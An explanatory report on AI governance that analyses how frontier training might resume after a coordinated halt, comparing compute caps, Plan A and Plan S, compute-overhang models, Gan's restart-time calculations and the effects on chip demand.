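# How frontier AI training would resume after a coordinated halt, and how a restart could be detected

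## What would a coordinated halt stop, and what would it leave running?

A coordinated halt is an agreement among several AI developers or states to stop training AI models above a stated limit. Most people who want one think that AI companies may soon build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms the best humans at every kind of mental work, and that nobody yet knows how to control it. Most proposals expect the halt to end one day, but what would happen then is much less clear. Training might resume at its old pace. It might also jump ahead, because a halt on training does not by itself stop people from making chips, finishing data centres or finding better methods. One party might also secretly resume training before the halt ends.

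No coordinated halt of frontier training appears to have begun as of early December 2026, and the designs below are all proposals. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group with the most detailed plan, gives that plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, according to an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with its director, Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

### How developers build a frontier model

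The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which turn an input into an output. A developer starts with random weights and has the model predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of data. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. This stage, called pretraining, has usually been the largest. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program, a scorer grades the attempts, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well.

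Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the developer runs the model to answer users or do work. This is called inference, and it brings in the revenue. Training and inference overlap, though. During RL, the model must produce attempts before they can be scored, so a good part of an RL run is inference.

All of this uses compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. (FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed, the number of operations per second.) A frontier training run is meant to produce a model at least as capable as the best so far, and it needs thousands of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years.

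Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and these gains multiply with the gains from hardware. If a run uses C operations, and each achieves A times as much as it would have in some base year, the run's effective compute is C × A. CFG, a European think tank, estimates the combined gain from compute and algorithms at 12–15 times a year.

Suppose a halt freezes C while A keeps growing by a factor g each year. After t years, a run at the cap has an effective compute of C × gᵗ. If g is 3, for illustration, that is nine times the original after two years and 243 times after five. A fixed cap therefore limits capability less each year. When the cap rises, a developer could also apply the improved methods to a much bigger run.

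### Capping the size of a training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction.

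This cap is low. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid new models trained with as much compute as some that companies were already giving away in 2025. They chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a cap that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. The parties could change the numbers later.

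To back up the cap, the treaty bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each does around 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might use 40%. At that rate, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but would need years to break the outright ban unless its owner linked it to others.

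Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, existing models would stay in use. Because better algorithms could offset limits on compute (C × A), they also want legal limits on research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. They expect the halt to last until the safety problems are solved, potentially decades. They argue that it has to be coordinated because, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to stop without wider enforcement, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years.

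Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would also temporarily halt training above a compute limit. They mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a ceiling common in regulatory proposals, but focus more on how to enforce a limit. Some measures would be built into the chips, such as hard limits on operations, licences that a chip needs in order to run, and designs that let a chip work only with a fixed set of others. They also propose a global chip registry, customer checks, export controls and quotas on chip production. They concede that not all of these measures are ready to deploy, and that the hardware changes are the least ready.

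The quotas make a large difference to what happens when the halt ends. A tight quota means the world's stock of AI chips grows slowly or not at all. Without one, the Button stops only the training runs, and chips that could perform much larger runs continue to accumulate during the halt.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also worry that better algorithms would soon make any fixed cap outdated. They propose that an expert panel revise the cap, guided by capability tests. If a new model matched the previous best score using less compute, the panel would lower the cap. That could work reasonably well for gradual gains, but the panel would learn about an improvement only after someone had used it.

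### Stopping something other than large runs

A blunter rule forbids all new training and allows only inference. Inspectors then have to check whether the chips are training at all, but don't have to measure the size of a run. AI companies could keep selling their existing models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a harsher global "Halt" on both the development and the deployment of frontier systems, which could need decades of research before it ends. Halting deployment would cut into inference revenue, which most other designs protect.

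Governments could instead restrict the supply of compute. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan prefers to let algorithms advance while sharply limiting the number of chips, which would perhaps gain 15–30 years. That figure is a guess from an online discussion in which nobody modelled it. The argument is still worth taking seriously, because a shortage of chips would outlast the agreement that caused it. New factories and data centres take time to build, whereas a developer with a full data centre could begin a banned run very soon after the ban ended. Limiting only data centres would restrict compute less effectively, since owners could put newer chips into existing buildings as far as the power supply allowed.

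A ban on capability research targets A rather than C. In the same discussion, another commenter argued that limits on giant data centres could fail completely if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. He would stop researchers from sharing such work and, if politics allowed, dissolve the AI companies and outlaw funding for the field. One of the plan's writers replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims, but he was open to the idea if the political will appeared. A third participant raised what looks like a harder problem. If American and Chinese officials both monitored the secret research, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could then run it without the other knowing.

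A capability threshold would stop models above some level of ability, regardless of how they were built. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model. Developers have since gone far past that level, so the same threshold today would cover most serious new models. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability as the main trigger because tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of. Regulators also can't test a model until it has been at least partly trained, whereas they can estimate a training run's compute before it starts.

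IFP, an American think tank, suggests a milder measure it calls "pacing". Once AI systems automate AI research past a set threshold, incentives would move compute and staff into inference, new applications or safety work. Kokotajlo favours something similar as an early step, such as a rule that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research. Neither measure is a halt, and both would leave a company with all its chips and most of its people, ready to switch back.

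### Plan A and Plan S

The fullest timetable is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026. The group calls its recommended course Plan A and says it is not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 2030 is rather late by his own estimate, while his co-author Thomas Larsen treats it as his median estimate.

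In one scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and in 2029 the new president makes a deal with China. According to an unofficial *Executive summary* of the scenario, each country then declares its compute, and the whole world stops all new training, probably with checks that chips are doing only inference. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, in which companies publish their algorithms and open their models to outside scrutiny but keep the weights private.

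Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the next stage in *Introducing Plan A*. From the early 2030s the United States and China go ahead with training in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both raise together, at the same rate. Around 2035 they stop again, once AIs are roughly as able as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on making superintelligence safe. The final restart comes in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox add that the halt may continue indefinitely if the safety problem remains unsolved.

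Plan A contains two halts and two restarts, but press summaries tend to omit this. Semafor called it a temporary pause of frontier research and Axios' *First look* (2026) called it a slowdown, and each label fits some of the years. The two halts differ greatly in what they leave running. The first stops training while governments negotiate. The second holds AI capability fixed while compute grows explosively. During it, the number of working AIs doubles once or twice a year, the economy grows faster than any country's ever has, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

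Kokotajlo warns that if the deal broke down, developers would race again with ten or even a hundred times more compute than they would otherwise have had. To address this, Plan A proposes that if the deal fails, the data centres built after it was made should be destroyed. This remedy depends heavily on whether governments would actually destroy them.

Plan S, for "shut it all down", avoids most of that build-up of capability. Frontier training and capability research stop worldwide, while existing models keep running. The scenario's writers think the best version is to stop making frontier AIs more capable, then resume after several years of thought about how to do it safely. They like Plan S more than one might expect, but they fear it would collapse into another race within a decade or so, and they note that a longer halt gives a hidden project more time. Plan A makes sense if the deal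 is fragile and more capable AIs help with safety research, while Plan S looks better if the deal is sturdy or those AIs are themselves a danger.

Nate Soares of MIRI takes the second view. In remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz collects in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares predicts that people working with AIs on safety would probably settle on wrong answers and continue anyway. He hopes that trying Plan A would at least produce evidence alarming enough to move leaders to Plan S. Other critics reject the premise of both plans, arguing that if superintelligence is nowhere near, a halt has large downsides and little point.

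### Agreed and secret restarts

An agreed restart is one that the terms of the halt allow. Examples would be the rise in Plan A's ceiling in the early 2030s, or a decision by the parties to Scher and colleagues' treaty to raise their cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Everyone knows the date and may begin then. The worry is how far AI capabilities would jump, which depends on how many chips and unused ideas have built up and whether the terms let developers use them all at once.

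In a secret restart, one party breaks the halt and hides it. It can use only concealed chips or stolen time on declared ones, so it probably starts small. It most needs time and good algorithms, and it can get the algorithms from public research if the halt lets that continue. Plan A allows this because its open projects also keep advancing, and Rodriguez and Cox report the group's view that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with them. Under Plan S, no one else is advancing, so even a slow secret project gains ground.

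A deal can also collapse openly, with every party racing again. Kokotajlo is referring to this case when he talks about a hundred times more compute. The build-up is the same as in an agreed restart, but there are no agreed terms.

The table below shows how each design's rules would affect five inputs. The entries are inferences from the proposals, some of which leave details open. "Growing" means that the rules allow growth, not necessarily that companies would pay for it.

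| Design | Chips | Data centres | Algorithms | Research staff | Inference revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap with research limits (Scher and colleagues) | Growing, tracked | Growing, monitored | Mostly frozen | Frozen in restricted fields | Growing |
| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Growing; frozen under a tight quota | Growing; held back by a quota | Growing | Growing | Growing |
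| Stop on all new training (Plan A's first halt) | Growing | Growing | Growing slowly, with few experiments | Growing | Growing |
| Limit on chips and data centres | Frozen | Frozen | Growing | Growing | Growing until chips run short |
| Stop on training and capability research (Plan S) | Growing unless limited separately | Growing unless limited separately | Frozen | Frozen | Growing |
| Capability ceiling (Plan A's second halt) | Growing very fast | Growing very fast | Growing, held back on purpose | Growing, mostly as AIs | Growing very fast |
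| Halt on development and deployment (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) | Growing, with fewer buyers | Growing, with fewer buyers | Frozen at the frontier | Frozen at the frontier | Frozen for frontier systems |

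## How large could the rebound in training be?

Most designs for a halt let the world keep adding AI chips, and several let researchers keep improving their methods. When the halt ends, developers could attempt a much larger training run than any they had done. The compute overhang is the gap between the largest run they could do and the largest they have done.

Developers might use all, some or none of the overhang after a halt. Suppose the effective compute of the best model (C × A, operations times efficiency) grows tenfold a year, and a halt lasts one year. Growth might resume at the old rate from the frozen level, leaving the best model a year behind the old trend. Developers might instead return to that trend by making up the missing factor of ten within a few months, so that the halt causes almost no lasting delay. Or a burst of faster growth might recover only part of the lost year.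 Any recovery of lost time counts as a rebound, because growth has to be faster than before the halt for a while.

### Two simple models of a restart

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay by Zach Stein-Perlman, compares two extremes. In one model, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the halt, and developers return to it once they are allowed to train again. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a halt of t months delays everything by t months. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. If a company that stops alone can jump back to the curve, it gives up little of its lead.

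Jeffrey Heninger describes the catch-up case in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, although he doubts that other technologies offer a precedent. He imagines a worldwide ban on AI progress that lasts five years and then ends completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers can immediately train with far more compute than before. Capabilities then grow extremely fast, or perhaps jump, until they return to their old trend.

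For that to happen, compute would have to be nearly the only thing developers lacked. Stein-Perlman doubts this, mainly because developers learn from each run. He argues that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, though he can't say how much better. At each new size, a developer finds out which settings still work, how often the hardware fails and whether the data is good enough. A developer that skips a size has to learn all of this at once, on a more expensive run. He also asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had done a run of the same size in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, a good part of the progress since 2018 came from something other than chips.

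He adds that AI progress leads to further progress, because better models help researchers work faster, bring in revenue, attract investors and staff, and sometimes produce useful data. A halt interrupts these gains, which makes a full catch-up less likely. This argument is weaker for the many proposals that keep existing models in use, since companies would still have their revenue and AI tools and would lose only the improvements.

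A rebound also requires that the limit end suddenly or that someone evade it. Stein-Perlman notes that some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, leave no overhang.

### A one-year halt in numbers

The size of the first run after a halt depends largely on how fast the largest cluster and training efficiency grow during the halt. A cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one run. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the largest cluster grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency grows 3 times. If both keep growing through a one-year halt, the first run afterwards could have 7.5 times the effective compute of the last run before it. If research stops but new chips keep arriving, the factor is 2.5. If chips are frozen too, the factor is 1, so the first run could be only as large as the last one.

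Published estimates are somewhat higher. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), cites a 2022 estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or about fourfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that efficiency grows about 3.5 times a year. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 14 a year, within CFG's estimate of 12–15.

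The table shows the effective compute of the first run after a one-year halt, as a multiple of the last run before it.

| What keeps growing during the halt | Compute ×2.5, efficiency ×3 | Compute ×4, efficiency ×3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and efficiency | 7.5 | 14 |
| Efficiency only | 3 | 3.5 |
| Compute only | 2.5 | 4 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

In this example, a 7.5-fold jump only returns developers to the old trend. Without a halt, they would have reached the same point by then in smaller steps. If the trend is 7.5 times a year, a 2.5-fold jump recovers about 5.5 months of ordinary progress and leaves developers about 6.5 months behind. With the higher growth rates, they would recover about 6.3 months and stay about 5.7 months behind.

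A longer halt allows a much bigger jump. If both kinds of growth continue through a two-year halt, the jump is 56-fold with the round numbers and 196-fold with the published ones. A developer would probably handle a 196-fold jump in one run less smoothly than a series of smaller ones, so Stein-Perlman's point about practice matters more as the halt gets longer.

The table also treats compute and efficiency as independent, which they probably aren't. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that better algorithms come from experiments and that experiments need compute. It measures progress by the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Under its assumptions, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of this measure. In its illustrative slowdown, AIs that can do one-month tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.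 If this is roughly right, efficiency would grow by less than the full 3 or 3.5 times in a year when chips are frozen or experiments are banned. The assumption is contestable, as the paper acknowledges, and it rules out an explosion of progress driven by software alone.

Companies could also stockpile training data during a halt. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that they might do this even under a rule that they spend all their compute on serving customers, and that engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. A company with a stockpile of useful RL attempts would have done part of its next training run before the halt ended.

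### Longer runs and a bigger share of the chips

The size of a run also depends on how long it lasts and how many of its chips the developer uses. Extending a run from three months to six doubles the number of operations, but the developer then gets its model three months later, trained with methods it chose six months earlier. If every developer may start on the same day, each has a reason to prefer a short first run, which would initially leave part of the overhang unused.

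A developer divides its chips between customers, experiments and its largest run, and the rebound could be larger if that run got a bigger share after the halt. Suppose the share rose from a quarter before the halt to three quarters afterwards. That alone would triple the run's compute, raising the factor of 7.5 to 22.5, well above the old trend. The gain is limited because the share can't exceed 100%, and customers would get worse service in the meantime.

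A developer could also take over chips that someone else is using. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference. OpenAI and the other best-resourced developers together probably used under half. OpenAI's share had been smaller a year earlier, so its compute had grown faster than the world's. A developer with a 15% share could in principle expand its compute more than sixfold with no growth in the world total. It couldn't rent every chip, but doubling its share seems possible. So a freeze on chip production wouldn't guarantee the factor of 1 in the bottom row of the table.

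Developers might also choose not to do the largest run they can. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a lull in the growth of pretraining that happened without a halt. Even the richest companies needed time to build data centres, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Researchers at Epoch expected the lull to end with GPT-6, which they thought would need more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If RL or inference offered better value than pretraining when a halt ended, developers might delay their first big pretraining run.

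Chips that pile up during a halt can also run more copies of whatever developers train next. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay pointed out that a model three times as large takes about nine times the compute to train but only three times as much to run. With nine times as many chips, a developer could train the larger model and then run three times as many copies as it could run of the smaller model before. If the copies do AI research, they would speed up the following training run as well.

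### Gan's restart times

All of this concerns the first run, but a full rebound would involve a series of models, each helping to build the next. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that, at full speed and with no halt, a developer would take 18 months to move through such a series from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at practically all mental work.

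Compute in the model grows as K(t) = K₀ × e^(gt), where K₀ is the compute at the start, t is the time in months and g is set so that compute doubles every six months. It keeps growing at this rate during a halt. Progress then follows a simple law:

speed of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^½

Research compute is half of the total. Research productivity rises tenfold from the start of the stretch to the end, because more capable AIs do better research. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. Compute quadruples each year, even during a halt, so for a given level of AI capability, research runs twice as fast after a one-year halt and four times as fast after a two-year halt.

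To find how long the stretch takes after a halt, think of it as a fixed amount of research to get through. At full speed, the amount done in the first Δ months is proportional to 2^(Δ/12) − 1, because the research rate doubles every 12 months. For the whole 18 months this comes to 1.83. After a halt of d months, every month of work counts for 2^(d/12) times as much. If the stretch now takes τ months, then

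2^(d/12) × (2^(τ/12) − 1) = 1.83

Solving for τ gives

τ = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / 2^(d/12))

τ is 11.24 months for a 12-month halt and 6.52 months for a 24-month halt. Gan derives this formula for a secret programme run by one of two equally advanced countries, but his companion paper covers a permitted restart, and its equations give the same times.

With a 12-month halt at the start, the developer finishes after 12 + 11.24 = 23.24 months instead of 18, a net delay of about 5.2 months. With a 24-month halt, the net delay is about 12.5 months. Gan also gives an example with a 36-month halt, in which the leading country finishes at month 39.6, 3.6 months after restarting and 21.6 months late.

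A one-year halt leaves the developer about five months late by the end of the stretch, and a two-year halt leaves it about a year late. This is the in-between outcome, though it moves towards catch-up over time. After the one-year halt, the developer restarts 12 months late and gains ground from then on, so the delay would shrink further if the stretch were longer.

### Changing the assumptions

These times are less precise than they look. The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it as an example, and Gan describes his own calibration as illustrative. Both papers are preprints, with Gan as the sole author. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all the output himself. The formula above is simple enough to check by hand, so the main doubts are about its inputs.

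The next table changes one input at a time for a 12-month halt at the start of the stretch. Except for Gan's baseline, the entries are calculated from his progress law.

| Assumption | Months for the stretch after the halt | Net delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Compute doubles every 12 months instead of 6 | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| No compute growth during the halt | 18.0 | 12.0 |
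| All compute goes to research after the halt | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| A quarter of compute goes to research after the halt | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| Speed is proportional to compute, with no ½ power | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| The full-speed stretch takes 36 months instead of 18 | 26.0 | 2.0 |

The size of the rebound depends heavily on how much compute grows during the halt. If compute stops growing, Gan's model reduces to Stein-Perlman's simple delay, and a one-year halt causes a full year's delay. Gan's six-month doubling time is also questionable, because it comes from a historical estimate of the compute used in training runs, whereas K(t) in the model is all the compute a developer has installed. Training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while if developers make runs longer or give them a larger share of the chips. The stock might therefore grow more slowly than Gan assumes, even if companies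 kept buying chips as before during a halt. The model takes compute growth as given, though Gan acknowledges that slowing AI could change the incentive to invest.

Developers or governments could change the fixed research share. A developer that restarts a year late has four times the compute, so it can repeat its old pace using an eighth of its compute for research instead of half. After two years, it would need only a thirty-second. The overhang makes a rebound possible, but a limit on the research share could in principle prevent it.

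The delay is smaller in the last row, where the stretch is longer, because the developer has more time to benefit from its extra compute. Gan includes the 36-month case as a slow one. He reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, has median forecasts of 9–18 months for this stretch, but that its 90th-percentile forecasts range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster.

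The model's omissions could matter just as much. It assumes that capability research stops completely during the halt, so no new methods accumulate. If researchers kept working, the rebound would probably be larger than Gan's figures. However, the times after long halts are probably too short, because developers in the model lose nothing by skipping sizes and they progress smoothly, whereas a real developer has to wait for each run to finish. If a run takes three months, only about two would fit into 6.5 months, one after the other. The 3.6 months after a 36-month halt is the most doubtful figure.

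Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives much larger figures than Gan's for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, mostly because the build-up is longer. If the 2029 deal broke down in 2033, an explosion of AI-driven research would happen 25 times faster, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year might then take two weeks, or less than a day. Gan's law, which doubles the pace for every year of build-up, would make research 16 times faster after four years and about 2,000 times faster after eleven. Neither calculation seems likely to hold that far out, since new models would still need time to train.

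Forethought raises two further problems. Under Plan A, algorithms would be published and an international body would decide which are too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could apply all the banned ones almost at once. As compute grows, more companies and countries could also start such an explosion, so the number of possible defectors rises along with its speed.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to carry out Plan A's proposed destruction of new data centres. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's data centres, or both could build theirs in third countries, where destroying them is less likely to start a war. If this worked, compute would fall back to roughly its level at the time of the deal, but the better algorithms would remain because published ideas cannot be destroyed.

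### Is a fast rebound dangerous?

The usual safety argument against a halt is that a fast rebound leaves less time with each new model. Stein-Perlman compares two years of steady progress with two years of no progress followed by the same gains all at once. He thinks the sudden version is worse because time is more valuable when dangerous models are near. At that point, researchers have more capable models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. Governments and auditors also adapt better to gradual change. The AI Futures Project agrees that slowing down is most valuable late in AI development, when moving too fast is riskier and AIs can do more of the safety work.

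Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a halt would shorten the time spent in the upper half of the capability range. At full speed, the developer covers that half in about 2.9 months. This falls to about 2.1 months after a 12-month halt and about 1.4 after a 24-month halt (calculated from his equations). A halt at the start of the range therefore adds time with weak models but leaves less time with strong ones. But 2.9 months is also short, so anyone who worries about the rebound should probably worry about the full-speed path too.

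The argument for a halt is that safety research done during it still helps afterwards. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A 12-month halt at the start, with the freed research compute moved to safety, cuts this to 15% if the developer then returns to its old pace. If the halt instead begins at month 1.5 and the developer rebounds by restarting with its full research share, the risk is 20%. The two versions differ in more than speed, but both risks are far below 75%, which suggests that safety research matters much more than the rebound in this model.

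This result depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value that reproduces another of the AI Futures Project's examples, in which regulation reduces the risk from 75% to 40%. In his scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, no matter how advanced the later models are. Work on today's models might not transfer that well to later ones. If safety knowledge loses half its value over the period, the same halt lowers the risk by about 44 percentage points instead of 60. If, as models improve, safety research also becomes three times as productive, the best time to halt moves from the start to month 9.2.

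The risk also depends on what happens in other countries. Gan finds that a 24-month halt by two countries, with safety research throughout, leaves a 7% risk if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI, and a 79% risk if the second country also finishes.

In Gan's model, the rebound can reduce risk. Gan separates the risk of using an AI model, which adds up month by month, from the risk of building a stronger one, which depends on how much capability is gained. A developer that moves quickly through the later capability levels spends fewer months at each. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month halt at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the time saved with dangerous models outweighs the time added with a weaker one. A halt that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe.

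In the model, gaining a given amount of capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a year or a week. People who fear the overhang would reject that assumption. A developer in a hurry might start training the next model before properly testing the last one. Gan acknowledges that a fast catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

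## Would companies keep buying chips and building data centres?

In Gan's model, the rebound depends heavily on whether a developer's compute keeps growing during the halt. Compute growth depends on whether companies would keep buying chips while barred from training.

Under most designs for a halt, companies could still use their chips to serve customers. But they also buy chips to develop better models, and they would lose that reason to buy while the halt lasted.

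### How developers divide their chips

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). It spent another $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates a roughly even split between the two.

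Epoch AI also used press reports to estimate that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Figures for 2026 come from the prospectus Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and serving free users took at most another 7%.

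| Developer and period | Research and training | Inference for users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66%, including internal use | at most 34% |

A halt wouldn't stop all of that 66%, because internal use includes Anthropic's own staff running Claude, which most halts would allow. Anthropic also told investors that customers want more than its compute can supply, so its low inference share partly reflects a shortage of chips.

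Final training runs account for a small part of what AI developers spend on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, training data generation and models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

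The best-resourced developers together use under half of the world's AI compute. If they spend half to two thirds of their share on research and training, a ban on all training and experiments would remove up to a third of the demand for AI compute, plus whatever smaller developers use for training. If final runs are a tenth of that research and training compute, a ban on the largest runs alone would directly remove only about 3% of demand.

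### Would demand for chips fall?

Heninger argues in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* that halting a technology slows progress in its inputs if it is a large part of the market for them. Very fast cars use jet engines but make up almost none of the market for them, so jet engines would keep improving if such cars were banned. Heninger says AI, by contrast, is a major market for GPUs (the type of chip NVIDIA makes) and the only market for TPUs (Google's own AI chips). He therefore expects AI regulation to slow progress in both, which would leave less catch-up growth afterwards.

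Chip makers now depend heavily on AI. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion (93%) came from data centres, so it would have little other revenue if those sales fell. Data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year, and the company expected total revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*.

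But Heninger's argument is about AI as a whole, and most halts would stop only part of it. Demand for inference is growing very fast. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Google's models processed four times as much text and other data per minute in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, and that revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rose 48%. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers a disappointing quarter. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year.

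Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* also notes that companies kept building data centres while their training runs grew slowly, so the growth of training runs could return "with a vengeance". This is decent evidence that companies don't need ever larger runs to justify new data centres. It is weaker evidence about what they would do during a halt, because people still expected better models during the slowdown.

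That expectation matters because companies are spending nearly all the cash they bring in, and in some cases more. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and planned to spend $720–740 billion over the year (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). In the same quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in (Finance.ua, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times). The results cut the market value of the largest technology companies by almost $900 billion. Bank of America thinks spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave a shortfall of about $163 billion (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026).

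A company in this position needs lenders and shareholders to believe in future growth. Heninger warns that investors would take even a temporary ban as a sign that the technology isn't the next big thing, and could quickly move their money elsewhere. Investors could lose confidence well before inference revenue fell. Anthropic, for example, has told investors that using AI to build better AI is central to its business, according to Mowshowitz.

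Existing contracts would slow any fall in orders. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) recounts a Reuters finding that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, and that it either couldn't cancel about 80% of this or would owe it regardless of use. According to Tom's Hardware's review of the individual contracts, Anthropic can leave its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only in narrow cases, such as a serious breach by the supplier. But it can leave its deal with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

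If Anthropic left that deal, however, the chips would still exist, and SpaceXAI would look for another tenant. Only cancelling a purchase from a chip maker would prevent new hardware from being made. A halt imposed by law might also give companies grounds to renegotiate contracts that look firm today.

### A one-year halt with inference allowed

Developers would have good reason to keep their chip orders during a short halt with a known end date. Anthropic buys capacity 12–18 months ahead, so a developer that cancelled its orders on the first day might have no new chips when training resumed. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers who were confident a fixed-term agreement would lapse could spend the time before it expired preparing to train more.

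Prices would probably fall, since the compute freed from research and training would go to inference. Suppose research and training take a third of the world's AI compute, and the total triples in a year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025. Without a halt, the compute left for everything else would grow to twice today's total. With a halt, it would grow to three times today's total, so buyers would have to use 50% more than they would without one. If each 1% cut in price raised use by 1%, prices would end up a third lower than without the halt. If it raised use by 2%, they would be 18% lower.

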